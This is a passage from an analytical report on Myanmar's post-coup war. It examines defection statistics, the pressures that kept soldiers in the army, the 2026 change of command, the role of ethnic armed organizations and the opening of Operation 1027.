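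Nobody outside the network knows how many informants there are, and its members have good reason to exaggerate the number. But because informants stay in their posts, low defection is weaker evidence of high loyalty. Kyaw counts as a serving officer in every tally. He also has to behave like one, so a disloyal officer may go on doing his job for years.

### The figures since 2024

The NUG's defence ministry claimed more than 20,000 soldiers killed, about 10,000 wounded, 3,874 defected and 20,000 deserted, according to a DVB report in Burmese from 21 October 2026. The figures cover only July 2024 to August 2026. Wars usually leave more wounded than dead, so a claim of twice as many dead as wounded is one reason to treat the ministry's counting with caution. In September 2026 the English headline of DVB's *Surrenders in Bago and Sagaing regions* (2026) combined separate figures when it credited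 the NUG with a report of "20,000 military fatalities and defections".

Most of the deserters were new conscripts, according to the NUG. DVB's Burmese service reported in September 2026 that, by the NUG's count, the military took more than 135,000 conscripts in the same 26 months. If all the deserters had been conscripts, about 15 percent of conscripts would have deserted, so the true share should be lower. By the NUG's figures, the army gained conscripts much faster than it lost them to desertion.

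People's Goal keeps a separate tally based on public statements by resistance groups and the media. For 2025 it recorded 1,039 defections, 945 of them by soldiers, along with 157 surrenders and 1,382 captures, according to Burma News International's *Over 2,500 POWs, Defectors, and Surrenders Recorded in 2025*. That is about 87 defections a month, compared with an average of 149 in the NUG's figures. The NUG may still be right, because a tally of public statements will miss people who leave quietly. People's Goal also said that about 80 percent were new recruits and few were veterans, so the career soldiers whom the two captains had set out to reach were mostly staying.

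The tally for September 2026 included only 12 defectors, 4 of them conscripts, along with 35 soldiers who surrendered and 169 prisoners, according to a DVB report in Burmese from 8 October 2026. The tally for October 2025 was 45 defectors and 80 prisoners, though Mon News' headline, *125 Junta Troops, Police, and Militia Members Surrender to Resistance Groups*, described them all as surrendering. Two months are too few to show a trend.

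The NUG gains from high figures, because they encourage its supporters and suggest to foreign governments that the army is failing. In his New Year address for 2024, its acting president cited mass desertions and surrenders as a sign that the junta's end was near, according to Radio Free Asia's *'End of junta is near' amid mass surrenders* (2024). The NUG's totals do not always agree, and press reports of its statements gave more than 15,000 departures in August 2023 but more than 14,000 two weeks later. Asia Business Daily described the 15,000 as soldiers who had deserted, although most of those on the NUG's register were police who had defected.

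In September 2026 state media announced that 322 PDF members had surrendered within a few weeks, but resistance sources and defectors dismissed this as propaganda, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Uses Surrender Claims to Mask Forced Conscription and Battlefield Losses*. The army itself may not know how many men it has lost. Defectors told People's Goal that officers often don't report missing men so that they can keep collecting the men's pay, and even take out loans in the men's names.

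## Why most soldiers stayed

For most soldiers, leaving the army meant danger for themselves and their families and a poor living afterwards. These risks probably did more to keep them in the army than belief in the cause did. Senior officers, by contrast, had wealth, positions and the army itself to protect.

USIP's October 2024 paper divides the military into three layers. By then the rank and file were badly demoralized and mostly unwilling to make sacrifices for Min Aung Hlaing. Mid-level officers, who command units in the field, were highly loyal until the defeats that began with Operation 1027 shook them. Senior leaders, most of them in Naypyidaw, felt secure until the north-eastern command fell. Some of what holds the army together affects all three layers, but most of it mainly affects one.

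### Closed bases, families and surveillance

Most officers live with their families in military compounds, and the army has its own schools, hospitals, banks and television stations. Officers' children often marry each other, and foot soldiers' sons often join the infantry. *Inside Myanmar's army*, a March 2021 New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, drew on interviews with four officers, two of whom had deserted. It reported that after the coup, most officers and their families could not leave their compounds for more than 15 minutes without permission.

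Kyed called the military "a parallel society in itself" in the interview carried by Mizzima. A soldier who leaves loses his job, his home and most of the people he knows. While he serves, he hears little about how people outside the military see the war. Defectors told People's Goal that the army had confiscated most soldiers' identity cards, which kept them from mixing with civilians and presumably made it harder for runaways to travel. Confinement can also drive soldiers to leave. One defected after the army refused to let him visit his wife, who died in hospital after a motorbike accident.

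The army controls married soldiers most strongly through their families. According to USIP, it holds the families of front-line troops hostage in barracks, pays the men's salaries to the families and punishes the families of defectors. A soldier at the front has a weapon and some chance of slipping away at night, but he has little cash, and if he leaves, his wife and children lose their income and may be punished. To get them out first, he has to secretly arrange their escape from a guarded base. A military doctor in Yangon told the New York Times that he wanted to quit, but if he ran away, "they will torture my family members". Even relatives abroad are not always safe. Kyed mentions a defector's sister in Dubai whom supporters of the military tracked down and harassed.

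Families can also encourage a soldier to leave. Wives have somewhat better internet access than their husbands, and they see how the war is going. A private's wife told People's Goal that the women on her base had a code for casualties. They asked one another how many bowls of mohinga, the noodle soup served at funerals, there were that day.

Surveillance makes it dangerous even to talk about leaving. Superiors watch officers in barracks and on Facebook. A former sergeant said that commanders had to report every day on what their soldiers were doing, and that soldiers did not trust each other at all. This distrust hinders mutiny more than desertion, because a soldier can desert alone but mutineers have to tell one another what they think.

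The army might also shoot a captured defector without a trial. Zin Yaw, a captain who defected, told Myanmar Now that those who had taken their weapons would probably be killed before they reached a tribunal (*Why thousands have left Myanmar’s military—and why most stay*). The NUG's cash rewards for weapons therefore encouraged soldiers to leave in the most dangerous way. Deserters could sometimes expect more leniency. As the army ran short of men, it offered an amnesty to those who returned.

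### Money, rotation and arrest

Patronage matters most to officers. Since Ne Win's rule, senior commanders have had tacit permission to make money from the areas they command, through mining, land seizures or crime. USIP writes that officers usually began to enjoy such privileges at the rank of major. Leaving the army therefore meant giving up this wealth or, for a captain, the prospect of it.

Ordinary soldiers got much less, but the army still controlled some of their money. Each had to keep a stake of 1.5 million kyat, nearly a year's wages at the lowest pay, in Myanma Economic Holdings, a military-owned conglomerate. Officers who refused lost their chance of promotion. According to Zin Yaw, some soldiers paid bribes of 500,000 kyat to get their own savings back. Soldiers also had to buy life insurance from a company belonging to Min Aung Hlaing's son, which returned the premiums without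 interest after five years. These schemes gave soldiers something to lose by leaving, but also a grievance. The conglomerate's yearly payments, on which poor military families relied, stopped after the coup.

Officers' rewards have shrunk too. The army promoted more men to major, apparently to widen loyalty, so most majors now command fewer than 50 soldiers, down from 100 to 150. Min Aung Hlaing also tried to bring the commanders' business networks under his control. By October 2024 he had arrested at least 15 senior commanders, including two lieutenant generals, for alleged crimes in their business dealings. The system had long encouraged such dealings, so almost any commander had reason to fear the same charge.

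Rotation prevents officers from building a following. A commander who wants to turn against the leadership needs time to find subordinates who will obey him rather than Naypyidaw, and colleagues he can safely sound out. The army has 14 regional commands. By December 2025, according to ISP-Myanmar (2025), Min Aung Hlaing had changed their commanders 50 times since the coup, and 23 commanders had lasted less than a year. Some of these changes were promotions or punishments for defeat rather than precautions against plots.

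The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, reported on a list of 25 lieutenant colonels whom the army had promoted to strategic commands. Twelve came from headquarters departments in Naypyidaw, and 11 of those went to areas with heavy fighting. Zin Yaw, who got the list from informants in the army, thought Min Aung Hlaing was worried about a mutiny. Whatever the motive, an officer from headquarters does not know the troops he takes over, which makes it harder for him to lead them in battle or in a revolt.

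### The army's creed, guilt and life outside

The army teaches recruits that it is their mother and father, and that it alone holds the country together. It presents itself as the guardian of the nation, of the Bamar and of Buddhism. Small Wars Journal's *Authoritarian Legacy* (2025) traces one of its slogans, "One Blood, One Voice, One Command", to the army that fought for independence, and says that it treats dissent as a form of treason. Tun Myat Aung, a captain who deserted in March 2021, remembered a film from his first year at the Defence Services Academy that showed the protesters of 1988 as frenzied animals cutting off soldiers' heads.

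This teaching makes protesters look like enemies, so they are easier to shoot, and it makes leaving shameful. Zay Thu Aung, an air force captain, told Myanmar Now that he would have defected sooner if he had not known his fellow officers would think him a disgrace. USIP judged in 2024 that the teaching had lost much of its force because the army was killing the Bamar Buddhists it claimed to protect. Many officers no longer believed in the army's stated mission. But an officer can think the coup was a mistake and still believe that Myanmar would fall apart without the army. ISP-Myanmar's *Prospective 4th Generation Tatmadaw* (2025) finds that every generation of army leaders shares the belief that the army is the guardian of the state.

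Soldiers who have taken part in atrocities have another reason to stay, because they may face trial or revenge if they defect. The danger is greatest for those who gave the orders, and Kyed says the resistance has no clear policy on how to treat them. USIP describes commanders as afraid of the resistance if they desert and afraid that the junta would retaliate against their families. Involvement in atrocities seems less likely to keep the lower ranks from defecting. The former sergeant on the People's Goal panel thought the infantry were both the worst human rights violators and the most likely to defect, because they had no protection and could not avoid the front, though this is only one man's impression.

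A soldier who wants to leave has to be able to contact the resistance safely, reach its territory and live there, and he has to believe that people will accept him. USIP found that these conditions were not yet in place for commanders. Defectors who crossed into Thailand or India often lived there without papers. Most soldiers have little education and few other ways to earn a living, and the sergeant said they would leave "in a second if they had something else to do".

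### Conviction, interest or entrapment

These pressures suggest three different explanations of why soldiers stayed. Some may have believed in what they were doing. Others may have judged that the army offered them the best life available. The rest may have wanted to leave but been unable to do so safely. One soldier can fit all three descriptions, but each explanation implies something different about when he would leave:

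- If conviction holds soldiers, they should keep fighting in hopeless positions, and those who leave should mostly be people who have changed their minds.
- If interest holds them, departures should rise as the rewards shrink, with the best-paid officers leaving last.
- If they are trapped, they should leave in large numbers wherever the obstacles disappear, even if their opinions have not changed.

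The mass surrenders best fit the explanation that soldiers stayed because they were trapped. In the six months to May 2024, more than 6,000 soldiers surrendered, including entire battalions, according to New Mandala. Many units gave up with little resistance. Encirclement removes several obstacles to leaving, because the enemy is just outside the base, the commander can give the order for everyone, and no soldier has to confide in his neighbours first. Families living on the base can leave too. A former captain told People's Goal that some commanders had surrendered their whole regiments and arranged for the families to defect with them.

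But even a convinced soldier will surrender when he runs out of food and ammunition. In a Washington Post investigation quoted by CFR and based on accounts from more than thirty soldiers, former commanders said that requests for reinforcements and ammunition had often gone unanswered. One soldier said that men in his battalion had dressed as civilians to buy food from villagers. Such surrenders show that most soldiers would not die for the regime, but not that they had wanted to leave a year earlier. Kyed also notes that very few went on to fight against the army.

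Police defected at a much higher rate than soldiers. They also risked punishment for leaving, so fear of punishment alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But police worked among civilians, and protesters appealed to them earlier. They may also have believed less in the army's mission, had less to lose or found it easier to get away. The comparison suggests that soldiers' isolation from civilian life helped keep them in the army, but it does not show whether isolation worked mainly by shaping their beliefs or by making it harder to leave.

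The accounts of two of the officers who spoke to the New York Times in 2021 suggest that conviction alone does not explain why soldiers stayed. Captain Tun Myat Aung said that he loved the military, and that it had become his family after his mother died. He deserted anyway, after finding spent rifle cartridges on a street in Yangon and learning that soldiers had killed civilians there. The other captain also said he was sad to see soldiers killing their own people, but he stayed on active duty.

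If rewards had kept officers in the army, more should have left when dividends stopped, majors had fewer men under them and commanders lost control of their businesses, but few did. Self-interest could still explain why they stayed if they compared a worsening career with life as a fugitive rather than with the career they used to have. That explanation would then depend on officers having no safe way to leave, as the entrapment explanation does, making the two hard to tell apart.

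Entrapment cannot fully explain why most soldiers stayed either. The people who guard the barracks, read soldiers' messages and shoot deserters need a reason to do it. Fear of their superiors can explain some of their obedience, but the army's top commanders have only each other to fear.

Senior commanders did not remove Min Aung Hlaing in 2024, despite open discontent with him. At one pro-military event, the crowd called for him to hand command to his deputy, Soe Win, according to Burma News International's *Growing Demands for Coup Leader General Min Aung Hlaing to Resign*. In August, soon after the north-eastern command fell, rumours spread that his colleagues had ousted him. He disproved them by appearing with the Chinese foreign minister, according to Radio Free Asia's *Junta dispels rumors of putsch as support for chief wanes*.

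There are two main accounts of why no commander acted. USIP emphasizes rotation, arrests and fear for families, while Michaels emphasizes the commanders' concern for the army's cohesion. Outside observers cannot tell whether a general stayed out of fear or out of concern for the army, because he would behave the same way in either case. If Michaels is right, the commanders were more loyal to the institution than to its leader, and their own safety also depended on it, because a split army could not protect any of them from the resistance or from a court.

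Most of the rank and file seem to have stayed mainly because they were trapped, at least from 2023. For the generals, a shared stake in the army and belief in its role probably matter more. Mid-level officers have some of the generals' privileges but are watched much more closely, and they could be held responsible for more than their men.

The army's control over soldiers and their families would also explain why the surrenders of 2023 and 2024 did not set off a general collapse. A resistance force that surrounds a base frees the soldiers there from that control, but not a battalion 300 kilometres away whose families still live in barracks and whose commander still reports to Naypyidaw. If this explanation is right, the resistance has to free soldiers one base at a time, unless the army's leaders turn against each other.

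### How much cohesion was left

In *Myanmar's military mindset*, Selth (2021) treats loyalty to the army as having many causes and sorts its members' attitudes into three levels. The personal level includes patriotism, deference, ambition, fear, economic self-interest and Buddhism. The institutional level adds discipline, indoctrination, isolation and suspicion of civilians. The third level, ideas about the state, adds nationalism and a fear of foreign interference. On this view, an officer who stops believing in the mission still has reasons to stay, including his career, his habits of obedience and his fear of the consequences. Selth concludes that progress in Myanmar depends on persuading the most senior officers to change their attitudes.

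Kyed argues that the defections since 2021 damaged the army's cohesion. She sees them as a sign of declining loyalty among the lower ranks, which the army's usual methods of indoctrination, promotion and control no longer prevented.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. In October 2021 Selth called the rate of departures unprecedented, and he noted a report that the army had arrested a senior officer in a critical command for planning to defect to an ethnic army. Ah Lynn and Kyed also saw no major split. Selth asks whether commanders and their units still obey, which was the better guide to whether the army would survive. Kyed asks whether individual soldiers still want to obey, which helps explain why so many battalions gave up quickly once they had the chance.

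Most of the evidence about soldiers' motives comes from people who left, and they differ in important ways from those who stayed. Kyed says that the earliest defectors were not necessarily front-line troops, and that some may have voted for the NLD and hoped the army would reform. Their reasons for leaving cannot show what an infantryman with no interest in politics thought. Defectors also depend on the resistance for safety and money, and they have good reason to describe their old comrades as either villains or victims. The sergeant described them as both, saying that soldiers would leave at once if they had other work, but also that those who remained were "really brainwashed" and would kill anything they were told to.

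The People's Goal report draws on about 54 online panels held from January 2023 to August 2024. Defectors made up just under half of the participants, and the organization's staff paraphrased what they said. The accounts agree about living conditions, such as confinement to base, deductions from pay and food shortages. They are less reliable on what serving soldiers would do next. After the fall of the north-eastern command, one captain said that the army lacked the means to retake the areas it had lost, but it regained many of them in 2025.

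Interviews with prisoners would avoid part of this problem, because soldiers of every opinion get captured, but prisoners speak under their captors' control. Accounts from serving soldiers are rare, and the two officers who spoke secretly to the New York Times were probably more unhappy than most. Nobody can survey the troops, so the share who stay out of conviction is unknown.

### The new commander-in-chief

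The handover of March 2026 gave discontented officers a chance to exert influence. Min Aung Hlaing prepared for it by removing officers who might obstruct him. He forced six lieutenant generals into retirement in the months before the election and three more in January, and a younger generation of officers took over most of the top commands (ISP-Myanmar's *Fourth-Generation Officers Rising to the Tatmadaw’s Top Ranks* (2026)). A military source told The Irrawaddy that the reshuffle during the election put loyalists in critical posts to secure him the presidency (*Myanmar Military Boss Stuffs Senior Posts With Loyalists Mid-Election*).

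On 30 March Min Aung Hlaing gave command of the military to Ye Win Oo, who had led the troops that arrested Aung San Suu Kyi in 2021 and had run military intelligence since before the coup. No intelligence chief had ever held the post. Six people, including diplomats, analysts and a defector, told Reuters that Ye Win Oo's loyalty to Min Aung Hlaing was the key factor in his appointment (*Myanmar's former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief*, 2026).

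A military source said that soldiers were "unhappy" with Ye Win Oo's appointment as commander-in-chief and that some had hoped for Soe Win, according to DVB's *Ye Win Oo appointed commander-in-chief at ceremony in Naypyidaw* (2026). The Star's *Myanmar’s junta chief expected to hand over top military post* (2026) quotes a source who said combat officers saw him as a "paper general". According to another assessment in the same article, his intelligence work had made ordinary troops respect him less and senior officers fear him more, because he had information he could use against them.

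Soe Win had the standing to lead the discontented, but he did not try. Michaels's sources say he refused the command and insisted on retiring. Four days before the handover, he reportedly told his subordinates to carry out their duties whoever became commander-in-chief.

Soldiers seem to have obeyed the new leadership. Bombing and repression increased after the change of command, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026). The September offensive in Rakhine is better evidence of obedience than the bombing, because air strikes need few willing people and the offensive needed many ground troops. It stalled, but there were no reports of a major unit refusing to fight.

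The reshuffles continued in October, when President Min Aung Hlaing moved his defence minister to the communications ministry and replaced him with Yar Pyae, the regime's chief peace negotiator (DVB, *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister*, 2026). In November Ye Win Oo, the commander-in-chief, made a former north-eastern commander the army's chief legal officer (DVB, in Burmese, 19 November 2026). Neither appointment is a sign of a split, but the two men can now each promote their own people. In *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs*, Selth (2026) sees the handover as confirmation that military intelligence has revived. That should make plots among other officers harder, but it offers less protection against a quarrel between the president and the commander-in-chief. One analyst in contact with military officials told Reuters that Ye Win Oo would comply with the president's wishes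 for at least two years.

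## Ethnic armed organizations as the backbone of the resistance

Only a few thousand soldiers left Myanmar's army to join the uprising. The ethnic armed organizations (EAOs) had far more to offer. According to The Irrawaddy, analysts soon after the coup commonly credited them with about 75,000 fighters and the new PDFs with 25,000 at most. South China Morning Post's *Myanmar’s ethnic armed groups* estimates that the EAOs already held a third of the country. Protesters who wanted to fight could therefore go to EAO territory, where experienced soldiers could train them.

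Those 75,000 fighters never formed a single army. The largest EAO, the United Wa State Army (UWSA), stayed out of the war, and others joined late or for their own reasons.

### Eight organizations

An EAO usually has a political body and an armed wing with separate names. The Karen National Union (KNU), on the Thai border, is the oldest and has fought the central state since 1949. *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that the KNU spent 2025 clearing almost all of the army's remaining bases from that border. The Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), whose armed wing is the Kachin Independence Army (KIA), operates in the far north. It marked its 66th anniversary in October 2026 by accusing the military of sabotaging the goal of a federal union, according to DVB's *KIO marks 66th anniversary by accusing military of sabotaging resistance goal* (2026).

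The Karenni National Progressive Party in Kayah State and the Chin National Front in Chin State were minor forces before the coup. The Karenni party's army had about 600 soldiers and the Chin front had fewer, according to Crisis Group's *Myanmar’s Coup Shakes Up Its Ethnic Conflicts* (2022). Both had observed ceasefires since 2012.

The Arakan Army (AA) was founded only in 2009. By May 2024 it held more land and ruled more people than any other armed group in the country, according to Crisis Group's *Ethnic Autonomy and its Consequences in Post-coup Myanmar* (2024). The AA wants a confederation, a looser union than the federal one the NUG has promised.

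The other three come from Shan State, near China. The Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) dates the Ta'ang revolt to 1963 and announced in January 2025 that it would set up its own government. The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) wants control of Kokang, a Chinese-speaking district on the border. The MNDAA and the United Wa State Army (UWSA) emerged from the break-up of the Communist Party of Burma in 1989. The Wa already have full autonomy and take little interest in who governs the rest of the country.

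The northern groups have the best access to money and weapons. In 2024 the KIA was fighting for jade, gold and amber mines that generate several billion dollars a year, by Crisis Group's estimate, though the KIA would get only part of that revenue. Later that year it captured Pangwa, a rare-earth mining town, but by August 2025 the military had retaken several of the jade mines. By comparison, the NUG and its supporters had raised only about $55 million for the whole resistance by late 2022, according to USIP. Michaels thinks the KNU is weaker than the northern armies largely because it lacks their access to war economies and arms markets along the Chinese border.

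The table shows each group's relation to the uprising and the number of captured towns it held in January 2025. The town counts come from BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Capturing and Controlling Towns* (2025).

| Organization | Captured towns held, January 2025 | Relation to the uprising by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KNU | 4 | Allied with the NUG |
| Karenni forces, old and new | 6 | Allied with the NUG |
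| Chin National Front and allies | 7 | Allied with the NUG |
| KIA | 16 | Fights alongside PDFs under its own command |
| AA | 25 | Backs PDFs but keeps aloof from the NUG |
| TNLA | 12 | Ceasefire with the military |
| MNDAA | 10 | Ceasefire with the military |
| UWSA | 2 | Neutral |

The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Effective Control in Myanmar* (2022) listed four major ethnic armed organizations as cooperating intensively with the National Unity Government (NUG). The Kachin Independence Army was one of the NUG's four main partners at first, but it began to distance itself politically in 2022, and it never let the NUG oversee the Kachin People's Defence Forces.

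### What they gave the new fighters

Protesters, lawmakers and striking workers who left the cities for the borderlands took refuge mainly in areas under the KNU, the KIO, the Karenni party and the Chin front. The EAOs then taught the protesters to handle explosives and small arms and to fight as units. Burma News International's *Myanmar rebels teach coup protesters to make war* includes a photograph of activists in basic training at a KNU camp that May. Some trainees went home to join underground cells in the cities, and others became the core of PDFs.

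Weapons were harder to provide. EAOs sold some and gave others away, but they armed their own troops first. In late 2022, USIP estimated that about 20 percent of PDF troops had military-grade weapons, another 40 percent had homemade ones, and the rest had none. Prices were highest in central Myanmar, far from the border markets, so resistance groups set up more than 70 workshops, which met about 30 percent of local needs.

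Some EAOs also sent experienced fighters and officers to serve in the new units. When an army splits, the soldiers who break away normally fill these roles, but few of Myanmar's defectors had taken up arms for the resistance.

Ethnic armed organizations and post-coup resistance groups eventually fought together. A People's Defence Force that operates in an ethnic armed organization's territory generally comes under that organization's command, whatever its ties to the National Unity Government. The Brotherhood Alliance also trained fighters from several post-coup groups and included them in Operation 1027.

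The ethnic armed organizations helped partly out of self-interest. Crisis Group found in 2022 that the KNU and KIO risked losing their standing, and perhaps facing new rivals, if they ignored public anger at the coup. Taking in young fighters and commanding them removed that danger. Even so, the KNU's chairman insisted for months on keeping to the national ceasefire agreement, and its leaders united against the military only after heavy clashes in December 2021. The TNLA, which had fought for decades with little notice from the Bamar majority, won sympathy by sheltering and training Bamar fighters, according to *'Profit from the coup'*.

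New forces with a weak patron could do a lot of damage but struggled to hold ground. The Chin front gave the Chinland Defence Force, a set of local militias, some training but fewer weapons than its leaders had hoped. The militias had to abandon the town of Mindat in May 2021 when helicopter gunships attacked. That autumn they reportedly ambushed one army convoy twelve times during its eleven-day, 160-kilometre journey. Both the Chin militias and their Karenni counterparts later outgrew the organizations that had trained them.

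### The Kachin army in Sagaing

In Sagaing Region, for example, the KIA and the PDFs both gained from working together. Sagaing lies between Kachin State and the central plains, and much of its population is Bamar. In March 2021 security forces shot dead two protesters in Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State. The next day the KIO warned that it would protect the people, and it soon seized an army camp.

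IISS's *After the coup, a war renewed* (2023) reports that the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) equipped and trained the People's Defence Forces (PDFs) that Bamar fighters were forming, put them under its command and pushed south with them. By July 2021, KIA troops were helping PDFs in Kawlin, nearly 100 kilometres beyond the Kachin border. By the end of 2022, the KIA had a foothold on the eastern edge of central Sagaing and could coordinate with PDFs in Magway, about 300 kilometres from Kachin State.

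In an early five-day battle near Katha, on the Irrawaddy River, the joint force sank military boats with rocket launchers and blew up trucks with landmines, while jets bombed its temporary base. The local PDF claimed to have killed more than 180 soldiers while losing three fighters, according to Myanmar Now's *People’s Defence Force in Sagaing says it killed 180 junta troops*. Those numbers are hard to believe, but most village groups could not have fielded rocket launchers or fought for five days on their own.

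The military had long tolerated some rebellion in the borderlands, but it regarded an ethnic army in the Bamar lowlands as a breach of the unwritten rules. In 2022 it began an air campaign to break the alliances between EAOs and PDFs. On 23 October its aircraft bombed a concert at a KIA brigade headquarters, killing at least 60 people, including the brigade's commander and many civilians. The KIA slowed its attacks inside Kachin State but kept supporting the PDFs in Sagaing.

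The regime next tried, with China's help, to draw the KIA into talks, but failed. In March 2023 it attacked the supply lines between Kachin and Sagaing, and in July it began an offensive near the KIA's headquarters at Laiza. IISS thought the aim was partly to pull Kachin fighters out of Sagaing and restrict the flow of weapons to PDFs. The regime could have concentrated on the PDFs themselves, so its effort against their supplier is good evidence of how much it thought the supplier mattered.

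The partnership was still capturing towns in 2025. KIA troops, several PDF battalions and two local forces attacked Banmauk on 15 September and took it five days later. The NUG announced that one of its military regions had commanded the operation. In CNI's *Behind KIA’s claim that PDFs led the Banmauk capture*, Sai Htay Aung, who leads a party of the Shanni minority, suggested that the KIA may have led the fighting and let the NUG take the credit because Banmauk is not in Kachin State. A Shanni armed group fights the KIA, so he is not a neutral witness. That group helped the military retake the town on 6 February 2026, according to Burma News International's *Junta regains lost territories after election*.

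The KIA has its own reasons for fighting in Sagaing. Its deputy leader, Gun Maw, called the region the "gate to our compound" in February 2026 and said the KIA had to guard it, although China had told it not to launch offensives. CNI's *KIA to control northern and lower parts of Sagaing Region*, which reports his remarks, adds that the KIA was supplying weapons to the AA, the Chin front and Naga groups. PDFs have needed the KIA more since the Wa stopped supplying weapons. The KIA makes its own ammunition and sells some to PDFs, according to CNI's *Wa group stops supplying weapons, PDFs shift to connecting with KIA*.

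### In place of a defecting army

When part of an army joins an uprising, it brings trained troops, officers, weapons and bases. Myanmar's resistance got all of these from the EAOs, but never enough. Crisis Group judged in 2024 that for many new groups an EAO's patronage was "crucial for their survival" and for their ability to fight experienced troops. On this argument, an uprising does not need part of the army to mutiny if the country already has other armies that oppose the regime.

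The EAOs did not create the armed uprising. By late 2024 more than 2,600 new armed groups had taken part in the conflict, according to ACLED's *Between cooperation and competition*, and many formed locally to protect their own communities. Most lacked the means to take a defended town. Before Operation 1027 the resistance had fully captured only two towns, M'kuiimnu in Chin State and Mese on the Thai border. In M'kuiimnu, local fighters persuaded seven soldiers and police, including a captain, to change sides in July 2021. In Mese, the last 18 soldiers surrendered in June 2023 after a combined force had taken the surrounding camps.

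The resistance took another 93 towns between late October 2023 and early January 2025. The AA, KIA, TNLA and MNDAA held 63 of the 95 captured towns, about two-thirds. With the KNU and the Wa included, the long-established armies held about 73 percent. Counting the Karenni and Chin coalitions as EAOs raises the share to about 86 percent, although much of their strength comes from fighters who took up arms after the coup. PDFs under the NUG's defence ministry held seven towns, or about 7 percent.

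These shares show who governed the towns after their capture, not who fought for them. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor found that joint operations were the most common way of capturing a town, so PDFs helped capture many towns that an ethnic army then held. The count also gives a border village the same weight as a city like Lashio, and it is now out of date. By June 2026 the military had recaptured 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, according to ISP-Myanmar (2026), which counts fewer recaptures than ACLED.

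Estimates of territory can exaggerate the uprising's gains. ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) estimates that "resistance forces" held 38 percent of the country at the end of 2025. Its map counts the United Wa State Army among those forces, although the Wa are neutral and ruled their area long before the coup. If ethnic armies did hold a third of the country in 2021, as estimated, much of the 38 percent is not new. But the two estimates may define control differently, so the difference between them does not reliably measure the resistance's gains.

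Ethnic armed organizations (EAOs) cannot do everything that defecting soldiers could. Mutinous troops weaken the force they leave and may show other officers that leaving is possible. They may also be stationed in or near the capital, as the Philippine mutineers were in 1986. The EAOs were already the army's enemies and mostly fight far from the capital, Naypyidaw. Their advance may even have helped the generals keep officers loyal, because the army teaches that it alone prevents the minorities from breaking up the country.

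### Armies with homelands to defend

In 2024 Crisis Group thought the resistance could probably take the capital and the other major cities only if the regime was already losing authority over its own troops. The resistance would also need active help from the ethnic armed organizations, most of which had little reason to give it. Their fighters are used to hills, while the army's aircraft and artillery are most effective on open plains. More importantly, each group wants a secure homeland with its own administration rather than control of the whole country, and by 2024 several had come close to getting one.

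The groups that did most to break the army's hold in 2023 were among the least committed to the NUG's cause. Michaels judges that the AA and the MNDAA seek neither federalism nor democracy. Early in the uprising, the AA's leader said he did not want street protests in Rakhine State because they would interfere with the group's political goals. Michaels writes that since taking most of Rakhine, the AA has introduced conscription and attacked Rohingya civilians, helping to drive 150,000 of them into Bangladesh in the 18 months to August 2025. The MNDAA has shot protesters and publicly executed prisoners.

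The MNDAA attracted PDF volunteers by promising to overthrow the regime, then made its own deal and handed back Lashio. In March 2026 it took the town of Kutkai from the TNLA, its ally in Operation 1027, according to ACLED's *Recent territorial clashes within Myanmar’s Brotherhood Alliance signal shift toward Beijing* (2026). CNI's *PDFs are being exploited by EAOs, analysts say* reports the harshest view of such partnerships, that EAOs put PDFs on the front line to seize land the EAOs want for themselves.

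This does not describe every group well. The KNU and the Karenni and Chin organizations support a federal democracy, at least in principle. An army that cares mainly about its homeland may also fight outside it to keep the enemy at a distance. According to Mathieson, in early 2026 PDFs that the AA had trained and equipped were advancing slowly with it into Magway, towards the military's arms factories. KNU-backed PDFs were attacking outposts in Bago, on the way to the central plains.

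Such campaigns help the wider uprising for as long as the EAO needs a buffer. According to CSIS's *Update on the Armed Resistance in Myanmar's Kachin State*, the KIA might join a march on Mandalay, or it might stop once it held Kachin territory and turn to defending it. Burma News International's *KIA Intercepts Junta Offensive Heading Toward Kachin-Sagaing Border* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a KIA-led coalition stopped about 150 junta soldiers at Momeik, in northern Shan State, before they reached neighbouring Mabein township, which the KIA controls.

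## Operation 1027 and the defeats of 2023 and 2024

The army suffered its worst defeats of the war against the Brotherhood Alliance, three ethnic armies that had largely stayed out of the war until October 2023. Over the next fourteen months, the alliance and other groups that took the opportunity to attack drove the army out of large areas along the Chinese border and most of Rakhine State, and captured two of its 14 regional headquarters. Whole garrisons surrendered, but no large army unit changed sides, so the period is the best evidence available on whether battlefield defeat can have the same effect as a mutiny.

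### The attack of 27 October 2023

The MNDAA led Operation 1027, named for its start date of 27 October, with support from the TNLA and small numbers of AA fighters. The MNDAA and TNLA had spent nearly three years recruiting, arming and planning under an informal ceasefire with the army, according to Michaels (2023) in *Is Myanmar’s regime at risk of collapse?*.

In a statement that morning, the alliance said it aimed to protect civilians and itself, extend control of its own territory, stop the army's air strikes and shelling, shut down online scams and eradicate the military dictatorship, as CNI News reported in *Three Brotherhood Alliance starts operation to prevent air strikes* (2023). International Crisis Group suspected that the last aim was mostly rhetoric. The main objective was probably Laukkai (also spelled Laukkaing), the chief town of Kokang, as Michaels (2023) argues in *Operation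 1027 reshapes Myanmar’s post-coup war*. The army had driven the MNDAA out of the town in 2009. Laukkai had since become a centre of scam compounds that preyed on Chinese citizens, and China probably consented to the attack.

Accounts differ on whether the NUG helped plan Operation 1027. Several people in the armed groups told Michaels that the alliance had not consulted the NUG. Zachary Abuza, of the National War College in Washington, wrote in Radio Free Asia's *Setbacks to junta mount as Operation 1027 spreads in Myanmar* that the NUG had begun planning and financing the operation more than a year earlier. The evidence of NUG involvement is stronger for the second phase, in 2024. USIP's *Myanmar’s Resistance Is Making Major Advances* reports that leaders of the alliance and the NUG met secretly in northern Shan State to coordinate that phase.

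The shooting started at about 5 a.m., and within half an hour there were reports of gunfire in Lashio, Muse, Kutkai and Namkham, according to BNI's *Three Brotherhood Alliance Launches Multiple Operations on Junta Positions*. The MNDAA quickly took Chinshwehaw, a border town on the main approach to Laukkai. Further west, TNLA fighters attacked around several towns to divert the army and keep reinforcements away. The alliance cut the two highways that carry most of the trade with China and destroyed several of their bridges.

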